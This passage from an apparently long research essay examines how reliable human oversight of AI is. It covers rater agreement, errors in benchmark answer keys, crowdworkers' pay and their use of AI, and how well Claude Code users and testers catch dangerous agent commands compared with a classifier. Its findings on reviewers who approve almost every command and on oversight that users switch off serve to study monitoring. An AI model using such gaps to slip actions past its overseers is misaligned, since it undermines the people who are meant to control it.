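The left side is 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. For rater A, (2p − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

The full method also estimates the base rate, as does the yes-or-no version in *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022). An employer could therefore estimate reviewers' sensitivity and criterion without planting any faults. But the method depends on the raters' errors being independent given the true label. If B and C miss the same well-hidden back door and A finds it, the method will count A's correct objection as a mistake and A would get a lower score.

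### A blind spot that raters share

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a blind spot of this kind. They told several language models to answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, and paid crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a sample of about 60 answers in each tone themselves.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
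|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If two workers each mark 2.2% of the assertive answers as containing an error, they must agree on at least 95.6% of all the assertive answers, and would look very reliable. But even if every mark were correct, each worker would have found less than a tenth of the errors that the researchers found.

The workers had access to the evidence, since the instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they may well have lacked time or a reason to bother. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. But the pay was the same for every tone, so it can't explain why they found fewer errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found more. The assertive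 tone seems to have either discouraged them from checking or persuaded them that the answers were right.

The researchers knew what they were testing and checked few answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap is too large for a few debatable facts to explain.

AI suggestions can also lead reviewers to miss the same things. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labeling videos using AI pre-labels, warns that higher agreement may mean less arbitrary variation or the loss of real differences between people. If reviewers agree more after they get an AI assistant, their employer can't tell from that alone whether they are reviewing better or copying the same suggestion.

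### How often people agree about AI outputs

Companies have measured agreement since the early days of preference training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired labelers made the same choice only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, when guessing would have given 25%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports higher agreement, both among labelers who had passed a screening test and supplied the training data and among labelers who had done neither.

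For OpenAI's 2025 test *GDPval*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared pieces of work in their own field, such as an AI's report and another professional's, and took more than an hour over each comparison. For HealthBench, another OpenAI test from that year, physicians judged whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) covers 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

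Two more papers show the extremes. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, raters checked objective facts, such as whether a computed value was within a stated tolerance.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Which summary is better | 72% |
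| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, screened labelers | Which answer is better | 73% |
| The same paper, unscreened labelers | Which answer is better | 77% |
| *GDPval*, professionals | Which piece of work is better | 71% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians | Whether an answer meets a criterion | About 77% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive | 56% |
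| *MKA* | Whether work passes a factual check | 99.8% |

The figures are not strictly comparable. *GDPval*, for example, counts it as half an agreement when one grader records a tie and another a win. The physicians passed 77% of answers, so they would have agreed on about 65% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, is a little under 0.4.

Agreement seems to depend much more on the question than on who answers it. Professionals who spent an hour on each comparison agreed about as often as labelers did in 2020, and the screened labelers agreed slightly less often than the unscreened ones. But near-perfect agreement on factual checks doesn't show that the checks are the right ones. Some benchmarks have wrong answer keys, and raters who follow them will agree on the wrong verdict.

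Agreement in *GDPval* was highest for the weaker models, because experts could easily tell those models' work from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as AI improves, even if the experts' judgment doesn't get worse.

An average can also hide how much agreement varies from item to item. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three sets of ratings and found that, for every criterion, raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items. Some disagreement is mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person chose a tie while the other preferred one of the answers. When neither chose a tie, the average kappa was 0.68.

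### Reasons for disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of AI answers on which raters had clearly disagreed. These pairs made up 39% of the MultiPref dataset and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement, in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Formatting played a part in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 ones. The request was open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%, respectively. For example, when a user asked the AI to pretend to be a database server, one answer described such a server and the other began to act as one. Values also played a part, especially in MultiPref, where 20% of disagreements involved two answers that refused a request in different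 ways. Factual errors and other faults played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. They are probably right, but their method is likely to undercount mistakes. They inferred the causes from the answers, where a difference in length is easier to notice than a subtle error. They agreed with each other only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Errors that every rater missed produced no disagreement, so they could not appear in the sample.

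In HealthBench, missing context seems to divide experts more than hard medical questions do. Physicians had sorted some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Those who graded the answers disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant details. Perhaps physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, and therefore on what a good answer would say. If a patient's age is missing, one physician may want the AI to ask for it while another accepts general advice.

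This evidence is observational, and the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A better test would be to add the missing details to a random half of the questions and check whether physicians agree more on those questions.

Some physicians passed more answers than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so few of the disagreements come from one physician being generally stricter than another. The criterion being applied accounted for another 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases, or inconsistently. That figure is too high, because it includes differences in quality between answers, which physicians often agree on. How often the physicians agreed suggests that these differences make up about a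 quarter of the remainder.

### Asking the same person twice

None of the HealthBench physicians graded a case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells, they gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, pathologists agreed with each other on such cases 48% of the time.

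If people agree with themselves barely more often than with each other, lasting differences in their training or values can't explain much of the disagreement. The pathologists were experts, and they saw the same slide both times. It's more likely that the cells are so close to the borderline that the diagnosis depends on what the pathologist happens to notice (a limit on sensitivity) or how cautious they feel that day (a shifting criterion).

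Weak preferences between AI answers are unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between answers, then chose again three days later without seeing their first choices. They were much less consistent when they had called an answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better". The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models. Ten people is a small sample, but the result fits the many disagreements over ties.

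Evaluators can also disagree even when each is consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were, then rescored some pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. Each rater's scores were highly stable. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle graded scales), was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters seem to have had steady but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. A shared definition might have settled this disagreement in a way that more time or skill would not.

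### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees made opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.34. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

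The 2021 result is slightly flattering, because it counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew as agreements. Without them, the committees split on 27%.

The organisers asked the senior reviewers of the split papers what had happened, and received answers about 99 papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Some reviewers described real differences over how much a contribution was worth. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

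Fatal flaws that only one committee caught seem to explain few of the splits. The organisers planned to accept any paper that either committee had accepted, unless it had a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four for that reason. This count doesn't include flaws that both committees missed, and there could be many, given that *BMJ* reviewers reported only about a third of the major errors planted in medical papers.

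Agreement within a committee was no guarantee either. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the variation in the 2014 scores came from each of three sources: quality that all reviewers could see, a reviewer's general leniency, and a reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. Once they removed leniency, the other two contributed about equally. They call the third source subjective, but it covers whatever the first two do not explain, so it could include a reviewer's ignorance of the subject or a careless reading as well as taste.

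They also point out that consistent decisions need not be correct. Two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree very well. As a partial check on correctness, they looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers after seven years. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but scores had no relation to citations among accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but this result fits the idea that reviewers are better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work.

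### Lack of capacity or an ill-defined question?

Better reviewers should converge on the same answer if the disagreement comes from a lack of capacity, but they will keep disagreeing about an ill-defined question until somebody clarifies it.

| Test | If capacity is the limit | If the question is ill-defined |
|---|---|---|
| Show a person the same item twice | They often change their verdict | They repeat it, but other people differ |
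| Recruit more skilled people | They agree more | They agree no more than before |
| Let people compare their reasons | Somebody sees a mistake and concedes | Both sides stand by their verdicts |
| Clarify the instructions | Little changes | Agreement rises |

The best evidence in preference data that cognitive capacity limits oversight seems to be that agreement falls with difficulty and rises with skill. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. But the hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, which may have been equally good, and even raters with unlimited ability would split on those. The evidence on skill is also partly circular. The researchers judged labelers by how often they agreed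 with the researchers and dismissed the lowest performers, so a labeler could do well by learning the researchers' tastes.

This test works only if skill is measured separately, for example by an exam in the subject. Borgohain and Mariathas tested something similar, whether physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, and found no effect. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

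Discussion between evaluators has mixed results. The researchers in the 2020 summary study agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. They may have noticed errors that a colleague pointed out, settled on a common standard, or given way to the most confident person. After reading the other committee's reviews, few of the NeurIPS reviewers conceded that that committee was right, as we would expect if their values differed. But people also dislike admitting mistakes, and about half of the answers described the paper as borderline, so those cases involved no real disagreement.

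The two causes can occur together. Experts who disagree about how much an experiment reveals about scheming may be missing something in the evidence, and they may also define scheming differently. A simple first test would be to show them the same evidence again a few months later. If many of them changed their minds, the disagreement would be due more to unreliable judgement than to settled differences of view.

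## Audits of labelling work

In an audit, people with more time, skill or evidence than the original reviewers judge the same items again. A disagreement points to a mistake by the original reviewers if the auditors are right, and the auditors can then look at those reviewers' instructions, deadlines and pay to try to work out the cause. Audits give weaker evidence about causes than experiments do, because the second review usually improves several conditions at once.

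Most public audits concern benchmarks, the tests researchers use to measure AI models. Outsiders can often see each question and its official answer, so benchmarks are much easier to audit than a company's private training data.

### Which items to recheck

The audit of *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models make decisions that suit a given character, sampled two questions for each combination of 11 characters and eight stages of life, or 176 in total. Three experts who had not helped build the test answered them without seeing the official answers. All three chose the official answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert then compared the official answer with the alternatives on those 19 and approved the official answer each time. This last step is the weakest, because people are slow to reject an answer they have been shown, as the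 Greek teachers were when they checked a proposed grade.

Auditors often recheck only the items where an AI model's answer differs from the answer key. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language AI models, collected every question that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly according to the key. This is an efficient way to repair a test, since a strong model will usually disagree with a wrong answer key. But faulty questions are much more common in this subset, so its error rate overstates the rate for the whole test.

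*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. The researchers had 508 questions, each with a reference database query that was supposed to answer it. Automatic checks had rejected at least one AI answer on 203 of them. People rechecked the 73 whose references the researchers already suspected, a random 40 of the other 130, and a random 40 of the 305 on which the checks had rejected nothing. The people rechecking did not see the AI answers, which could have revealed which group a question came from.

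Three of the 40 references from the 305 apparently trouble-free questions were defective, or 7.5%. The estimate for all 508 questions was 17.5%, which implies a rate of about a third among the 203. An audit of those alone would have nearly doubled the apparent error rate, while assuming that the other 305 were sound would have lowered it to 13%. (The sample of 40 is small, so the true rate among the 305 could be anywhere from 1.6% to 20.4%.)

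### Easy questions with wrong answers

*Jais 3* cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. Gema and colleagues, who created the corrected test MMLU-Redux, estimated an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. In the worst-affected subjects, the errors changed how models ranked.

Some of these errors have little to do with expertise. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes several wrong answers in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The official answer to one problem is 150 instead of 240 because the worked solution in effect assumes that Nancy eats one apple a day. Any adult who reviews school maths could have found this mistake by redoing the sum, so haste, inattention or having no reason to redo it are more likely causes than a lack of expertise.

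### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who created it, told reviewers that they did not have to check a question writer's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. A review took about three to five minutes.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% were incorrect or misleading. Phan and colleagues' own audits, including two of 300 questions each, found lower error rates.

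| Audit | Questions | Share in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% |
| The same, if one dissenting expert is enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | 29% |

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% could come from different definitions of an error. Counting an answer as an error when only one reviewer disagrees with it adds seven points, and FutureHouse also counted answers that were misleading but not flatly wrong.

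Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle 689.

The corrections don't show that almost three quarters of the official answers were wrong, because some changed only the explanation, which isn't scored. The models' scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score rose by 10 percentage points across all the text-only questions and by 38 on those with changed wording or answers. If its score on the others stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the text-only questions. Scores for four of the other six models with published results give the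 same figure. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so fewer than 26% of the questions had a wrong answer, unless there are more among the unsettled questions. AI models also suggested some of the corrections, so the experts may have leaned towards answers that models tend to give.

The first reviewers most likely missed errors in biology and chemistry because of their time limit and instructions. FutureHouse could often use published research to settle whether an answer was correct, so the evidence existed, but the reviewers were allowed to skip looking for it. A longer review would have cost more, and nobody has repeated the first review with a longer time limit to see how many errors it would catch.

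Expertise probably mattered more for other questions. One was about a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. If the two models are identical, the acceptance rate should be exactly 1, but the official answer was that it falls below 1 because of tiny numerical differences between calculations on the chip. A reviewer who knew the algorithm well might have seen the confusion in five minutes, while someone less familiar with it might have spent an hour on the question and still accepted the explanation.

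Missing information better explains many of the 689 unsettled questions, which depended on unstated assumptions, outside references or knowledge that the auditors lacked. Among the questions that failed the first check, auditors could judge nearly all the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine, and found more than a third of them wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they left around seven in ten undecided. But some of those may have stayed undecided because Zhai and colleagues concentrated their repairs on subjects with reproducible answers.

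Phan's team also raised the error rate by selecting questions that leading AI models answered incorrectly, because a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key appears to have failed. Suppose 10% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly but never match a wrong key. For every 100 submissions, 18 sound questions and 10 faulty ones pass this filter, so 36% of those that pass are faulty. If reviewers then caught half of the faulty ones, the finished test would still have an error rate of 22%. An auditor could not work out the reviewers' 50% miss rate from the finished test without records of the questions they had rejected.

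### Programming problems with unfair tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The AI receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes hidden automatic tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

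OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a new group rechecked 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because a model can sometimes pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

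The 2024 reviewers were looking for exactly this kind of problem, so poor instructions don't explain why they missed these flaws. A general lack of skill isn't a good explanation either, because OpenAI used expert engineers both times.

In 49 of the 82 cases, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes that differed from the original programmer's. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. Noticing a narrow test is demanding because a reviewer often has to imagine other correct fixes and work out whether they would pass. The failed attempts by o3 provided examples that did not exist in 2024, so missing information probably contributed to these misses, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the auditors saw the attempts.

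In another 26 cases, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one original code change fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. A reviewer could find this by comparing the tests with the description, so a shortage of time or attention is a more plausible explanation for missing it.

A larger panel would also catch more faults without new evidence. If each engineer has an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault and one objection is enough, three engineers find 66% of faults and six find 88%. The 2026 auditors had the further advantage that repeated failures by a strong model gave them a reason to expect faults.

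### Preference and safety labels

Preference labels are harder to audit because two careful people can prefer different answers. The clearest mistakes concern facts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports one in RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. A user asks why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The benchmark labels a generic statement about school safety in China as better than an answer pointing out that clouds are harmless. Every chat model the researchers tested disagreed with the label.

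This label could come from a blanket rule to prefer the more cautious answer or from careless reading, but not from ignorance about clouds. If it appeared in training data, it would teach a model to go along with a false premise.

One bad item in RM-Bench, which is a test set, doesn't show how common such labels are in training data. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues is a better guide, because crowdworkers in it missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found in assertive answers. Leading companies rarely release their training labels, so outsiders can't measure the error rate directly, but they can learn something from the people who do the labelling.

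### Raters' time and training

In 2025 the *Guardian* interviewed American workers who rated Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, they earned $16 to $21 an hour, and one described pressure to work faster even on medical subjects. She imagined someone newly diagnosed with bladder cancer looking up the information she was editing.

Google replied that raters' outside feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a hurried rating would distort Google's measurements of its product rather than train the product badly. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation (2025), which reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors.

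A survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reported in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, suggests that such complaints are common. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer. It also measured opinions, not errors, so it can't show how many more faults the workers would catch with more time or training.

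Pay may explain why people accept work they don't understand. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Workers who aren't paid to wait have a good reason to take a medical task rather than skip it. If they misjudge an answer, the company would seem to lack expertise, although it might already employ someone who could have judged the answer correctly.

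Newer investigations also describe poor working conditions. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report that accuses the platform Outlier of luring workers with false promises of flexible, well-paid work, then underpaying and tracking them. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) describes AI data work as essential but largely precarious.

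Companies are hiring people with more specialised skills. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes corporate professionals facing layoffs, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees who train AI outside working hours. Hiring these people should ease shortages of expertise, but a specialist who starts rating after a full day's work may be tired. An employer could check for this by comparing the same person's errors on hidden test items between days when they also work their main job and days off.

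### Raters who ask an AI

A rater who lacks time or knowledge can also use a language model. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers did so on one text-summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs.

The newest estimates come from Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which uses data collected in July and August 2025. They gave people a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in 8% of 50 responses from Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and in 84% of 49 responses from MTurk. All the participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so a high approval rate does not guarantee that someone works without AI.

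These figures do not estimate AI use among people who rate AI answers. A written survey response is much easier to paste from a chatbot than a series of ratings. Xu and Malkin also had no certain way to identify AI use, and they counted people who used it only to polish their writing.

If the same thing happens in rating work, adding more raters may not add independent opinions. Suppose three people judge each answer, the majority decides, and everyone who uses AI copies the same model. If 8% of raters use AI, copied ratings will form the majority on about 2% of answers. That share rises to 35% if 40% of raters use AI, roughly the middle of Veselovsky's range, and to 93% if 84% do. If the same model also wrote the answers, it would largely be rating its own output.

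When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific users not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, down from four, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the responses. This suggests that many of those workers had little motivation to write careful answers themselves, even when they couldn't paste them in.

Researchers often fail to deal with the problem even when they expect it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Among those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The figure was 60% for people with more than five years' experience, so the others may have missed some. About one in seven of the 44 had left such answers in their data without any special treatment. (Nine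 of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in this survey.)

A rater who uses AI to find a source for a factual claim, then reads the source, may catch more errors than one working alone. If the rater just copies the AI's verdict, the employer is paying human rates for another AI opinion.

### What pay changes

Paying less per label can cost more overall when much of the work is unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23. Because they still paid everyone, the cost of 100 usable labels rose from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number of labels from local students cost $68.75, and the students were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

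In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues randomly offered MTurk workers bonuses for high-quality work. The bonuses improved quality on some tasks, such as proofreading, but not on others. The researchers concluded that bonuses help only when extra effort produces better results and the bonus is large enough for workers to care about. This is close to a test of whether incentives are what limits the quality of the work. A bonus might persuade a rater to recheck a sum, but it won't give them the medical knowledge to judge which chemotherapy suits a patient.

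To pay for quality, an employer has to measure it. A common method is to hide test items with known answers among the ordinary work, like the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose. Suppose each batch contains ten hidden items, five of them faulty, and a rater earns a bonus for judging at least eight correctly. Someone who guesses will earn it about 5% of the time, and someone who is 90% accurate 93% of the time. A rater who passes everything will score five and never earn it. If only one of the ten were faulty, that rater would score nine and always earn it.

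Mistakes in the answer key for hidden test items cause raters to be scored wrongly. If 15% of the key's answers are wrong, a rater who is always right will miss the bonus 18% of the time. Raters who learn which answers the employer wants can then earn more by repeating the employer's mistakes, so it is worth auditing the test items before tying bonuses to them.

If raters are paid for agreeing with each other, nobody has to know the right answer, but raters can be rewarded for guessing the majority view. Suppose 5% of answers are faulty, and careful raters catch 60% of the faults and object to 2% of the sound answers. If their errors are independent, two careful raters will agree on 93.9% of answers. A rater who approves every answer without reading it will agree with a careful rater on 95.1%, and so earn slightly more than a second careful rater would.

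The employer can fix the problem in this example by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, as kappa does. One way is to measure how often two raters' verdicts match when they judge different answers, and pay only for the extra agreement when they judge the same answer. A rater who passes everything then earns no bonus, because their agreement is 95.1% in both cases. Two careful raters would agree about 90.7% of the time on different answers, so each earns a bonus for the additional 3.2 points of agreement on the same answer.

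Even this scheme discourages a rater from reporting a fault that nobody else can see. The other raters will object to the faulty answer 2% of the time, the same rate as for sound answers, whereas they object to 4.9% of answers overall. An expert who finds the fault therefore earns more by keeping quiet. Hidden test items can be used to reward that expert, but only if someone has already found or planted a fault of the same kind.

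## Records of review in deployed systems

Participants in experiments know they are being studied, and they usually lose nothing by approving a bad output. Usage logs, investigations and interviews cover people whose mistakes have real consequences. But nobody planted the errors in their work, so these records rarely show how many they missed. The records also seldom include a comparison group that did the same job with more time, better information or different pay.

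### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The approval rate can't show whether many people click through without reading, though Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests they do, and it may be right. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9%, which is more than real users do. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a usage study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that only 0.8% of the actions of agents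 that customers had built on its models appeared irreversible.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The approval rate also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

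Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan is easier to read than a shell command, and people often reject a plan because they want something different. So the gap between 39% and 3% could come from users paying closer attention to plans, finding more to object to in them, or both.

To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether each command may run, blocked 937, or 89%.

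The published figures are enough to work out how far the two overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. Testers who paid this little attention would add almost nothing as a second check.

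The danger was in the text on the screen, so missing information probably doesn't explain most of the misses. Some testers may not have been able to read shell commands well. But a tester who read only one prompt in seven, and judged those perfectly, would do about as well as the average tester did. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked safe commands, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity or criterion.

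Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. That looks like a vigilance decrement, but testers may also have come to expect safe prompts after seeing so many. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to insert the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. A follow-up could give some testers a break and show others a few obviously bad commands along the way. Fatigue would be the better explanation if only the break helped, and expectation would be if only the bad commands helped.

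The testers were also not working on their own code. Developers might read the prompts more carefully if they could lose a week's work, or less carefully if they had a deadline. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can approve obvious dangers at a very high rate, but a poor estimate of how often Claude Code's users do.

Anthropic was also defending a product change, as it published these results to explain why the classifier would replace permission prompts as the default on several of its plans. The classifier compares favourably with people clicking through prompts, but in March Anthropic had written that the switch was arguably a regression for somebody who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

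An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at Anthropic. An employee had refused each action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangers that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is more realistic than the experiment but less fair, because users chose their own mode and people doing risky work may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

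### What experienced users do instead

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and half of them last less than about 45 seconds.)

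Anthropic believes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even these users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

Some of the rise in interruptions may have nothing to do with closer monitoring, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. When Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common cause, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help to carry on alone.

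People who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the tool, so they may have trusted it more from the beginning. Anthropic could account for this by following the same users over time. To find out whether approving fewer steps makes people miss more errors, it would have to randomly assign users to the two ways of working.

Customers' agents show a similar pattern. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step takes too much time when there are thousands. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway.

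For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into the instructions and plan beforehand and into reviewing the result afterwards. Many split the work into small tasks, which may have made watching seem unnecessary.

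The developers used four shortcuts in reviewing results:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
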